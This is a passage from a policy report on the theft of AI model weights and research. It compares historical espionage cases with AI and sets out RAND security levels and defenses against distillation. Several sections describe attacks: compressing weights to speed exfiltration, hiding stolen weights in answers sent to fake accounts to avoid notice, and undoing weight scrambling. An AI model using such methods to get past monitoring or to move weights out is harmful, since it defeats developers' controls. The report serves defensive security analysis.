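Soviet atomic espionage had larger consequences. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave its secrets to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Estimates of the time he saved the Soviets are similar. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said it was one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

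Flerov had a reason to play down what the spies contributed. When former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, Soviet scientists published the secret record to defend their own achievement. But Dean had no reason to flatter Soviet physicists, and his estimate was almost the same. Fuchs could supply information, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and make its own plutonium and conventional explosives.

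History Today considers a saving of one to two years insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades, but the timing may have mattered more than the length. Without that saving, the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, and the United States would have entered the Korean War in mid-1950 as the only nuclear power. However, an article from the Federation of American Scientists points out that the West was not inclined to exploit its monopoly while it lasted, so it may have lost little when the monopoly ended early.

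The Soviet Union never used an atomic bomb against the United States, so its bomb program was self-use. The program still limited the risks American presidents could take for the rest of the Cold War, although espionage accounts for only the first year or two of that effect.

The best-documented case of direct damage involves EternalBlue, an attack tool the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It let an intruder run code on another computer over a network. According to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the NSA kept the flaw to itself for five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017.

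In May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses. Britain's National Audit Office found in its *Investigation* that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Health officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. A researcher limited the damage by finding a way to switch the program off.

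NotPetya followed in June. It also displayed a ransom demand, but it permanently destroyed the data. The White House put the damage at $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. Among American companies, the drug maker Merck lost $870 million and FedEx about $400 million.

Neither attack is a clear case of exploitation. WannaCry's operators demanded money from anyone whose computer it infected. NotPetya's main target was Ukraine, where the security firm ESET found 80 percent of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). It also hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom. Steinberg and colleagues believe that Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. If so, the damage to American companies was partly exploitation. Otherwise, the costliest known attack with a stolen American hacking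 tool was self-use that harmed American companies incidentally.

The theft of EternalBlue also doesn't account for the whole $10 billion. NotPetya's makers got into victims' networks by tampering with updates to a Ukrainian tax program. They also added Mimikatz, a French programmer's tool that extracts Windows passwords from a computer's memory. It let NotPetya spread to machines without the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

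These cases don't show that damage is always worse than lost advantage. Damage is easier to count because companies report what they spent on repairs, while there is no similar record of the loss from a shorter nuclear monopoly. Ranking them also tends to mean comparing a likely loss with a merely possible one. Suppose a stolen training method costs American companies $2 billion a year for 18 months, or $3 billion in all. A weakness in a military system could do $100 billion of damage, but only if an enemy uses it before the military replaces the system. The expected loss from the weakness is larger only if the chance of that is above 3 percent. Dollar figures leave out deaths and lost battles, though, which are the best reason to worry about exploitation even when it is unlikely.

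### When reliance becomes a weakness

The NotPetya attack on the Danish shipping company Maersk shows how reliance can multiply damage. Maersk's global network depended on about 150 servers called domain controllers, which control who may use which systems. Maersk had set them up to restore one another after a failure but had not planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Employees had to fly its data to Britain. The attack stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports, and the company needed ten days to rebuild its 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

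Identical AI systems, such as drones that share one recognition model, could fail together in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with people, who usually err individually and in different ways. If a hospital network uses one model for both its main system and its backup, someone who knows the model's weakness may therefore be able to make both fail.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a target's reliance on technology without stealing it, though, as they did when they brought down Maersk's systems without needing to copy them. A thief also comes to rely on what it steals. A ministry that runs its offices on a stolen American model takes on the model's weaknesses, which the developer can look for in its own copy.

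The theft of American fighter designs could have led to either kind of use. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), which examines China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters, reports that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including the fighters' designs. In a separate case, the businessman Su Bin admitted conspiring with two people in China to steal military data between 2008 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. His co-conspirators were Chinese military officers. The charges covered data on the C-17 transport plane and certain fighters, and the group wrote reports about the stolen data addressed to the PLA's General Staff.

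China could use such data to build a better fighter of its own (self-use) or to work out how to detect and shoot down American ones (exploitation). Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was more worried about self-use. East Idaho News' *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a 'Major Problem'* (2013) reports that he told senators the time a rival would save was a bigger problem than any specific vulnerability. Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013) reports that he was confident the classified material was well protected, but "not at all confident" about the unclassified material. Kendall would probably not have announced a weakness in a plane the United States was selling to its allies, but no public evidence contradicts him.

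Experts disagree about how much the theft helped China develop its J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, who says espionage made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been. It also quotes Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War, who estimates that Russian know-how and espionage together cut China's lag behind the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. His estimate doesn't show how much of that gain came from espionage alone.

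Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are so complex that a rival with the plans can still fail to match the original. They point to China's long struggle to build a good jet engine and to reports that it rushed the J-20 into service with known shortcomings. Their evidence is several years old, and China has since replaced the J-20's Russian engine with one of its own. But both sides in this dispute describe self-use. No public evidence shows that China has used the stolen data to defeat an American fighter, though it would have little reason to reveal such a method before a war.

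Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 also raised both possibilities. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. If Iran's account is true, Iran defeated the drone before it had one to study. Iran later displayed drones of the same shape, and in 2018 Israel shot down one it described as a copy of the RQ-170. That flight was self-use under the definitions used here, because its target was Israel. There is no public evidence that Iran copied more than the airframe, or that it used what it learned to bring down other American drones.

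### Damage that stays hidden

Two Chinese hacking groups used American tools for years without the public knowing. Both tools came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. Check Point's *Jian* reports that one of the groups, APT31, cloned an Equation Group tool in 2014. The tool let an intruder already inside a Windows computer take full control of it. APT31 used the clone from at least 2015 until early 2017, when the defense contractor Lockheed Martin reported it to Microsoft.

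The other group, Buckeye, began using a version of an Equation Group tool in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec's *Buckeye* suggests that the group may have rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an American attack. If so, the NSA lost control of the tool by using it. Buckeye also delivered the tool through its own program, which used a Windows flaw then unknown to Microsoft, and within six months it had a version that worked on newer computers.

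Buckeye is known to have used these tools against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, probably to get information. That is self-use, although the group had earlier attacked mainly American organizations. APT31's case may be exploitation because Lockheed Martin's role suggests an American target, but Check Point describes this only as a possibility.

Both cases show that hostile use can stay hidden for years, but self-use can too. The public did not learn about Buckeye's attacks with the borrowed tool for about three years. The hackers in both cases were using the tools all along, whereas a state that saves an attack for a crisis risks losing the opportunity while it waits. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that the owner repairs a weakness or replaces the system, the chance that the weakness still works after three years is only 34 percent (0.7³).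 Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that gained access to American infrastructure in case of a conflict, is the nearest real example of such waiting, and American agencies found it before any conflict began.

Hidden damage is therefore most dangerous in systems that their owners rarely inspect or replace. A commander who has never seen a drone's recognition model fail may rely on it completely in the first battle of a war, which is when an enemy would gain most by revealing the weakness.

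### Why self-use can matter more

The main objection to the view that exploitation is worse is that self-use can make a rival stronger in general. A rival that catches up gains every later use of the capability, including hostile ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Tu-4 mattered less as a bomber than for the work of copying it, which modernized the Soviet aircraft industry from its design bureaus down to its smallest suppliers. Thousands of workers learned new skills, and the Soviet space program later adopted the project's management methods. In October 1951 a Tu-4 carried out the first airdrop of a Soviet atomic bomb. Espionage had sped up the bomb's development, and the bomb and the copied plane together were a greater threat than either would have been alone.

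Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, makes a similar argument about China. He retells a journalist's account of how China made the aircraft company McDonnell let Chinese factories build parts of the airliners China was buying. As the factories learned to make nose cones and fuselages, new Chinese fighters appeared with better-made fuselages. Because China deliberately joins civilian and military research, Tromblay concludes that any technology provided to a Chinese organization will help the country counter the United States militarily.

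In the airliner example, general manufacturing skill passed from one use to another, but it doesn't follow that every product will. A stolen model that improves an online shop's customer service adds little to an air force. The transfer was also part of a deal that McDonnell accepted, so better protection against theft would not have prevented it.

Even where the skill is general, a theft contributes only the time it saves. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb without Klaus Fuchs's spying, and in 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, thought the Soviets might have one between 1950 and 1953.

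Still, the objection is right that a fair comparison includes all the harm that follows from a theft. A single act of exploitation, such as blinding a squadron of drones, usually harms the United States more than a single act of self-use, such as running a hospital on a stolen model. But one theft can lead to thousands of uses over several years. If it brings a rival a general capability much sooner, the total harm includes both the lost advantage and the extra chance of exploitation during that time. By that measure, stealing a training method that a company uses only in its own products could be worse than stealing one drone's recognition model. The drone theft would be worse if American forces depended heavily on that drone and could not replace its model quickly.

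### Where the historical comparisons fail

Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy from the start. By contrast, Tupolev had four B-29s to copy and still needed two years, thousands of drawings and hundreds of factories. Soviet mills could not roll aluminum to American dimensions, so his engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet for each part.

Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity also applies differently to stolen software. In War on the Rocks, they give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively low error rate. At that rate, a program of five million lines would have 29,500 defects to find and fix. This is a serious obstacle for a country writing software for its own fighter, but a thief who copies a finished program also copies the corrections. The slow progress of the J-20 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a thief could use stolen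 weights.

Models also lose their value much faster than weapons do. China received some Tu-4 bombers from the Soviet Union and retired the last of them in the late 1980s, about forty years after the first Tu-4 flew. But saving a few months by stealing a model matters more when the whole lead is less than a year.

Once Microsoft knew about the flaw that APT31 was using, a single update stopped both the original American hacking tool and its Chinese clone, SecurityWeek reported. A weakness in an AI model may have no such fix, because it comes from what the model learned in training rather than from a faulty line of code. Retraining the model to resist one misleading pattern may leave it open to others.

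But fixes can be easier to install for AI than for other software. Microsoft released an update for the EternalBlue flaw on March 14, 2017, two months before WannaCry, but many computer owners had not installed it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, if it has a better version. It can't do the same for weights that people have downloaded, or for a drone with no connection to its manufacturer.

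After WannaCry, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the leak of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. A missile can be fired only once, whereas anyone could copy EternalBlue, one of the leaked tools, and use it without limit. But Microsoft's software update protected every computer that had it from EternalBlue, and no update can make a stolen missile harmless. Stolen model weights have the more dangerous property of each, since thieves can copy them without limit and the developer can't disable the copies.

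## What security spending buys

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model, so most protection has to come before the theft. Ordinary precautions will stop a hobbyist, but not an intelligence service that can spend a year targeting one company.

### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

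| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider's access | Few storage sites, restricted ways to use the weights, an insider program |
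| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect weights in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and neither is meant to stop insiders.

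SL4 and SL5 both address attacks by state hackers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. SL4 should therefore protect a company against China only while its model is not one of China's few highest-priority targets.

The upper levels also require independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of getting through any one layer, two layers would cut the chance to 4 percent and four would cut it to 0.16 percent. But this works only if the layers are independent, because an administrator with control over two of them can defeat both at once.

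The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on state attackers ranged from the belief that SL3's measures would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the equipment it requires did not exist.

### The scale for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for protecting unpublished techniques, ISL1 to ISL5 (the "I" stands for "insight"), based on the same five classes of attacker. It adds measures to those for protecting weights. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 and ISL2. That choice would suit a company worried about a spy agency that wants to run its model, but it would protect less against a rival AI developer, which may gain more from the methods.

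A company can lock weights in a few servers, but researchers need to read, discuss and use training techniques. The insight scale therefore centers on compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups their work requires.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data.

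With almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, she reads it in a well-secured repository that any other employee can also read. At ISL2, the training team's leader gives her a summary, because she doesn't need the full recipe. At ISL3, the recipe has its own compartment with a codeword. A researcher cleared for that compartment writes a summary without the secret details and sends it to her through a logged channel, where software raises an alert because nobody has made such a transfer before. A hacker who took over Chen's account would get the full recipe at ISL1, but only the summary at ISL2 or ISL3.

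Security spending helps largely by reducing the number of people who can lose a secret. Suppose each employee with access has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking the secret or being hacked, independently of the others. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them loses it within a year is 99 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 20 have access, the chance is about 10 percent.

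At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a spy hired into one team can't read another's files. The company also limits employees' foreign travel, requires them to report certain relationships, and plants slightly different false versions of a secret to find out who leaks it. At ISL5 nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once or on the secrets from home, and some employees may have to live on site.

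Companies may be unable to meet ISL5 alone. It calls for staff with security clearances or equivalent vetting, and for buildings that meet the intelligence agencies' standards for handling highly classified information. The government grants clearances, and the buildings can take years to construct and approve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe limiting access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so this could deny some of their best researchers access to their most valuable research.

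Compartments also slow research, because new ideas often come from combining work done by different teams. The experts who wanted strict measures and those who stressed the costs mostly agreed that the threat was real and the costs would be high, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified those costs.

### Few copies and few people

At SL3 a company keeps its weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers can't make copies of their own. They still have to work with the model, so RAND describes three ways to let them:

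- Researchers use functions that the security team has checked, which return the model's answers or the results needed for training. Even a function that returned one weight at a time would be unsafe, because someone could call it until they had them all.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server, but can take only a small amount of data out.
- Researchers work freely in a room with no outside connection, and guards stop them from carrying storage devices in or out.

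RAND would limit the second kind of access to 100 people, the third to 50, and permission to copy the weights to 20. Some of its experts thought weights could be safe only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

As an example of the second arrangement, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 300 years to take a 4-terabyte model this way, or about 21 years if the researcher could first compress it to 250 gigabytes, a sixteenth of its size. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take the compressed file in five months. The quota therefore protects strongly against one employee, but less well against a hacker who has taken over the system that manages the accounts.

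### Protecting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder with full control of the server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The key never leaves that part, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers, so even the server's administrator can't read the weights.

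RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step. In mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical tampering with the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the work was still unfinished two years later. For that paper, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists and leaders what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

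Confidential computing doesn't stop a spy who pays for access to the model, since the chip releases answers to any customer. It also doesn't protect the weights if the approved code has a flaw that leaks them.

### Vetting and watching employees

An SL3 insider program includes background checks for all employees and new screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed, so a company needs technical limits as well.

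At ISL3 on the insight scale, a company restricts copying and screen capture on work computers and uses software to detect sensitive material leaving the company. These controls might have stopped Linwei Ding from copying text out of Google's files, or exposed the copying much sooner, but they would not stop an employee from memorizing a short technique.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a frontier model's weights gives the defender an advantage, because a thief who steals them over a network has to move several terabytes without anyone noticing. The time this takes, in seconds, is:

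T = 8S / (cR)

S is the size of the file in bytes, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it, and R is the rate at which data can leave, in bits per second. A 4-terabyte file contains 32 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring it would take about 9 hours, less time than many security teams need to investigate an alert. At 10 megabits per second, it would take 37 days.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a cap of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which for this file is 200 gigabytes a year, or about 51 kilobits per second.

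| Rate at which data can leave | Full 4-terabyte file | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.9 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 2.3 days |
| 51 kilobits per second | 20 years | 15 months |

RAND reports a heated debate about whether such caps are practical, because a commercial model has to send answers to its customers. If each customer receives ten pages of plain text a day (about 30 kilobytes), a site under the 51-kilobit cap could serve roughly 18,000 customers. A service with 100 million daily users would need about 5,500 such sites, each with its own copy of the weights. That may be workable if a "site" is one group of servers rather than a whole data center. But if each customer also receives one image a day, a site could serve only about 360.

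### What compression changes

The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the model further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later.

The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. The thief sends only the list and each match's position in it, then rebuilds an approximate model and trains it a little more to recover its abilities. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad test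 of knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

There are three reasons to be cautious about applying this result to a frontier model. First, weights normally take up 16 bits per parameter, so 1.15 bits is about fourteenfold compression, not sixteenfold. Second, a larger model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Third, Brown and colleagues think still larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test what the largest model could still do.

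Some frontier models are already compressed. Kimi K3's published file uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter. Reducing such a file to 1.15 bits would shrink it only about fourfold, so at 10 megabits per second a thief would need more than nine days, rather than 2.3, to take a 4-terabyte file.

Brown and colleagues also modeled a complete theft. Their thief has already broken into a server, can read the decrypted weights, and hides pieces of them in answers sent to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. The stolen model is about the size of GPT-4, each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. Under these assumptions, the theft takes 6,000 days if the weights are uncompressed and 375 days if they are compressed sixteenfold. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2 percent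 to 69 percent.

The result depends just as much on the assumed chance of detection. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief with the compressed file would succeed only 2 percent of the time. Better monitoring could therefore remove most of the advantage the thief gains from compression. Confidential computing would prevent the thief from reading the decrypted weights in the first place.

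Brown and colleagues tested three defenses. The first was to retrain a model so that its weights had fewer patterns for compression to use, but this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed the second in 2023. The developer periodically changes the weights in ways that do not affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. But a thief can undo much of the scrambling with a mathematical method that Shlegeris also described. In the tests, an attack using this method easily recovered one layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

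The third defense, a forensic watermark based on existing techniques, worked best. It hides a short code in the weights that records where and when the server held that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without an error. But a thief repairing a compressed model might train it on a thousand times as many tokens, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The watermark helps investigators trace a stolen copy once they have found it, but it can't prevent the theft. Investigators are more likely to find a copy if a company sells access to the model than if a spy agency keeps it on its own machines.

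### Defenses against distillation

None of these measures stops a customer from collecting a model's answers. To counter this, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in their September advisory that companies monitor how customers use a model, alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, and share information with each other.

Monitoring looks for patterns that an honest customer would rarely produce. The agencies' examples include a personal subscription with the traffic of a large company and a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. RAND advises adding up suspicious behavior across all accounts as well as within each one, because a distiller can spread its requests over thousands of them.

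Blocking a suspicious account alerts its owner, who can switch to another, and the Chinese companies have automated that switch, according to an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. If the AI company subtly alters its answers instead, the distiller collects flawed training data. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the user when they are highly confident that a request is malicious. The distillers can counter this too, using systems described in the advisory that check the quality of the answers.

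Secretly altering answers to suspected distillers could harm honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. If its software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others, it flags 900 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers. A stricter test that catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.01 percent would flag 600 distillers and about 100 honest customers. Customers can complain if their accounts are blocked, but an engineer who receives subtly faulty code may put it into a product and never learn why the product failed.

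Sharing information would help because a campaign spread over several developers and cloud services may look small to each of them. Anthropic called for such coordination in February. But companies would have to tell their competitors and the government more about their customers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The company called the evidence early, and it can count only the distillation it recognizes. Reuters later reported that better safeguards had delayed Moonshot and Z.AI, which supports the claim. But Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models, so one company's success can shift distillation to another company's models.

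Cutting the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba by 99 percent would still leave 288,000. That may be enough to teach a narrow skill, since the s1 experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples. The defenses also can't detect a company that buys logs of honest customers' conversations from a reseller.

### Equipment that an enemy may capture

An army must assume it will lose some drones. *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a white paper from a supplier of military electronics, recommends encrypting stored data, erasing it quickly when the drone detects tampering or loses contact, and letting the computer start only with approved software. Erasing can be fast because the drone only needs to destroy the encryption key, without which the encrypted model is useless.

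The white paper, written by a seller of this protection, says a captured vehicle "yields nothing of value." But a drone that works without a radio link must carry its own key, and a skilled captor may find it before the drone destroys it. Choosing when to erase is also difficult. If loss of radio contact triggers erasure, an enemy can disable the drone's AI by jamming its radio. If the drone waits for clear signs of tampering, a crash may break the sensors that would detect them.

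### Which measure addresses which harm

No measure in the table can tell a thief who plans self-use from one who plans exploitation. Preventing a theft prevents both.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies and limits on outgoing data | Stealing weights over a network | Stealing ideas small enough to remember |
| Confidential computing | Copying weights from a hacked server | Hostile use through a rented account |
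| Vetting and monitoring employees | Copying by insiders and planted agents | Knowledge that people take to a new job |
| Compartments | Losing many training methods at once | Losing a single method |
| Comparing software with a protected reference copy | Secretly changing the system | Poison already in the training data |
| Distillation defenses | Copying skills on a large scale | Small data sets and resold logs |
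| Tamper protection | Studying a captured model to find its weaknesses | Attacks developed on similar models |

The reference copy is the main measure listed here that protects integrity. RAND recommends keeping a read-only copy of the approved security software and frequently comparing it with the software in use. A developer could run the same check on the model's weights to detect whether someone had replaced them with an altered version, but this would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer approved it.

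Security spending cannot prevent some losses. A developer gives up control of model weights and research once it publishes them. A competitor can lawfully hire a researcher and benefit from that person's skill and judgment. Rivals can also discover techniques themselves. Some techniques are easy to spot from outside, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the idea of reasoning models as an example. Security mostly delays the spread of insights, and the length of the delay depends on how soon somebody else would have had the same idea.

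### Where developers stand and what the levels cost

The companies' public statements about their security mostly describe their own measures, not the results of outside tests. Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The standard was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic's policy excluded some well-placed insiders and state programs that specifically target the company. This level of protection is closest to SL3, but weaker against insiders.

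In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, such as SL4 once a model could largely automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level the company meets today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed types of security controls without giving a RAND level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many AI developers already have most of the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, but they did not inspect any company. The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic reached business systems, so it provides little evidence of how well the company protects its weights. Gekker and colleagues list better methods of auditing AI companies' security among the ten most important priorities, which suggests that outsiders still lack a good way to check. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they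 work for Irregular, which sells such assessments.

Staffing gives a rough idea of the cost. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's employees, whichever is larger. For SL4, it recommends about 100 or more, including at least ten with direct experience of state hackers. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff for SL3, or $100 million a year if each cost $500,000. That is about as much as one large training run, and it excludes new buildings, special hardware and the research time lost to tighter rules.

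## Should the United States spend much more on protecting AI?

People who want the United States to pay for much stronger AI security, or to make companies pay for it, rely on an argument with five premises:

1. The American lead in AI matters for national security.
2. Theft would transfer much of that lead to an adversary.
3. The adversary would use what it took in harmful ways.
4. Spending on security lowers the risk of theft at an acceptable cost.
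5. Companies left to themselves will spend too little.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. But the premises don't have to be certain to justify the spending, because protection against a very large loss can be worth paying for even when the loss is unlikely.

### Whether a secure lead makes the country safer

According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China almost certainly has a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A lead in AI matters most directly in hacking, because the country with the best models can find software flaws first, then repair its own systems or attack others.

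Critics worry that a secure lead would intensify a race. If Beijing believed that the United States was close to a decisive advantage and that China could no longer catch up by copying, it would have more reason to disrupt the American effort. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, points out that a country can catch up by innovating faster or by slowing its rival down. Saboteurs could delete saved copies of a partly trained model, plant bugs in the training code or take data centers offline. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance and compare the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence.

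Poor security can also intensify a race. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and wants to spend three months testing a dangerous model before going further. If its lead is secure, it resumes work five months ahead. If theft has already cut the lead to two months, the same pause puts it a month behind. The choice is real, because Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to slow development, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

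A secure lead makes a pause in AI development easier to risk, but a government could also use that lead to race harder. Some measures against theft, such as limiting who can access the model weights, also make sabotage harder, though they can't protect a data center's power supply. The danger of a race is therefore a good reason to pursue diplomacy, but it doesn't justify leaving the models unguarded.

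### How much of the lead a thief could take

Skeptics say that theft adds little when anyone can download a model nearly as good. Kimi K3 is their best example. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results of three tests. The first used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and the other two used a simulated company network.

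| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that the model used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete takeovers of the network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' surrounding safeguards. That is the right comparison for judging theft, since a thief who ran the weights privately wouldn't have those safeguards either. A stolen frontier model would still have given a hacker much more help than K3 did. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the missing safeguards as a caveat because ordinary customers don't get the models in that form.

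The advantage doesn't last, though. K3's 17 steps slightly exceed the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in the British institute's spring test, which seems to have used the same network. So an open model had caught up with one of the best American models from earlier in the year. This favors concentrating spending on protecting the newest models, especially unreleased ones, over protecting everything equally.

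Other skeptics argue that China lacks chips more than it lacks secrets, and copying files from a server wouldn't give it more chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

On those figures, the United States has about 5.3 times as much compute as China. If American training methods were also twice as efficient, its effective advantage would be about 10.6 to 1. If China stole those methods, the advantage would fall by half, to 5.3 to 1. China's chip shortage does little to stop a spy agency, which needs few chips to run one private copy of a stolen model.

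### Whether adversaries would do harm with it

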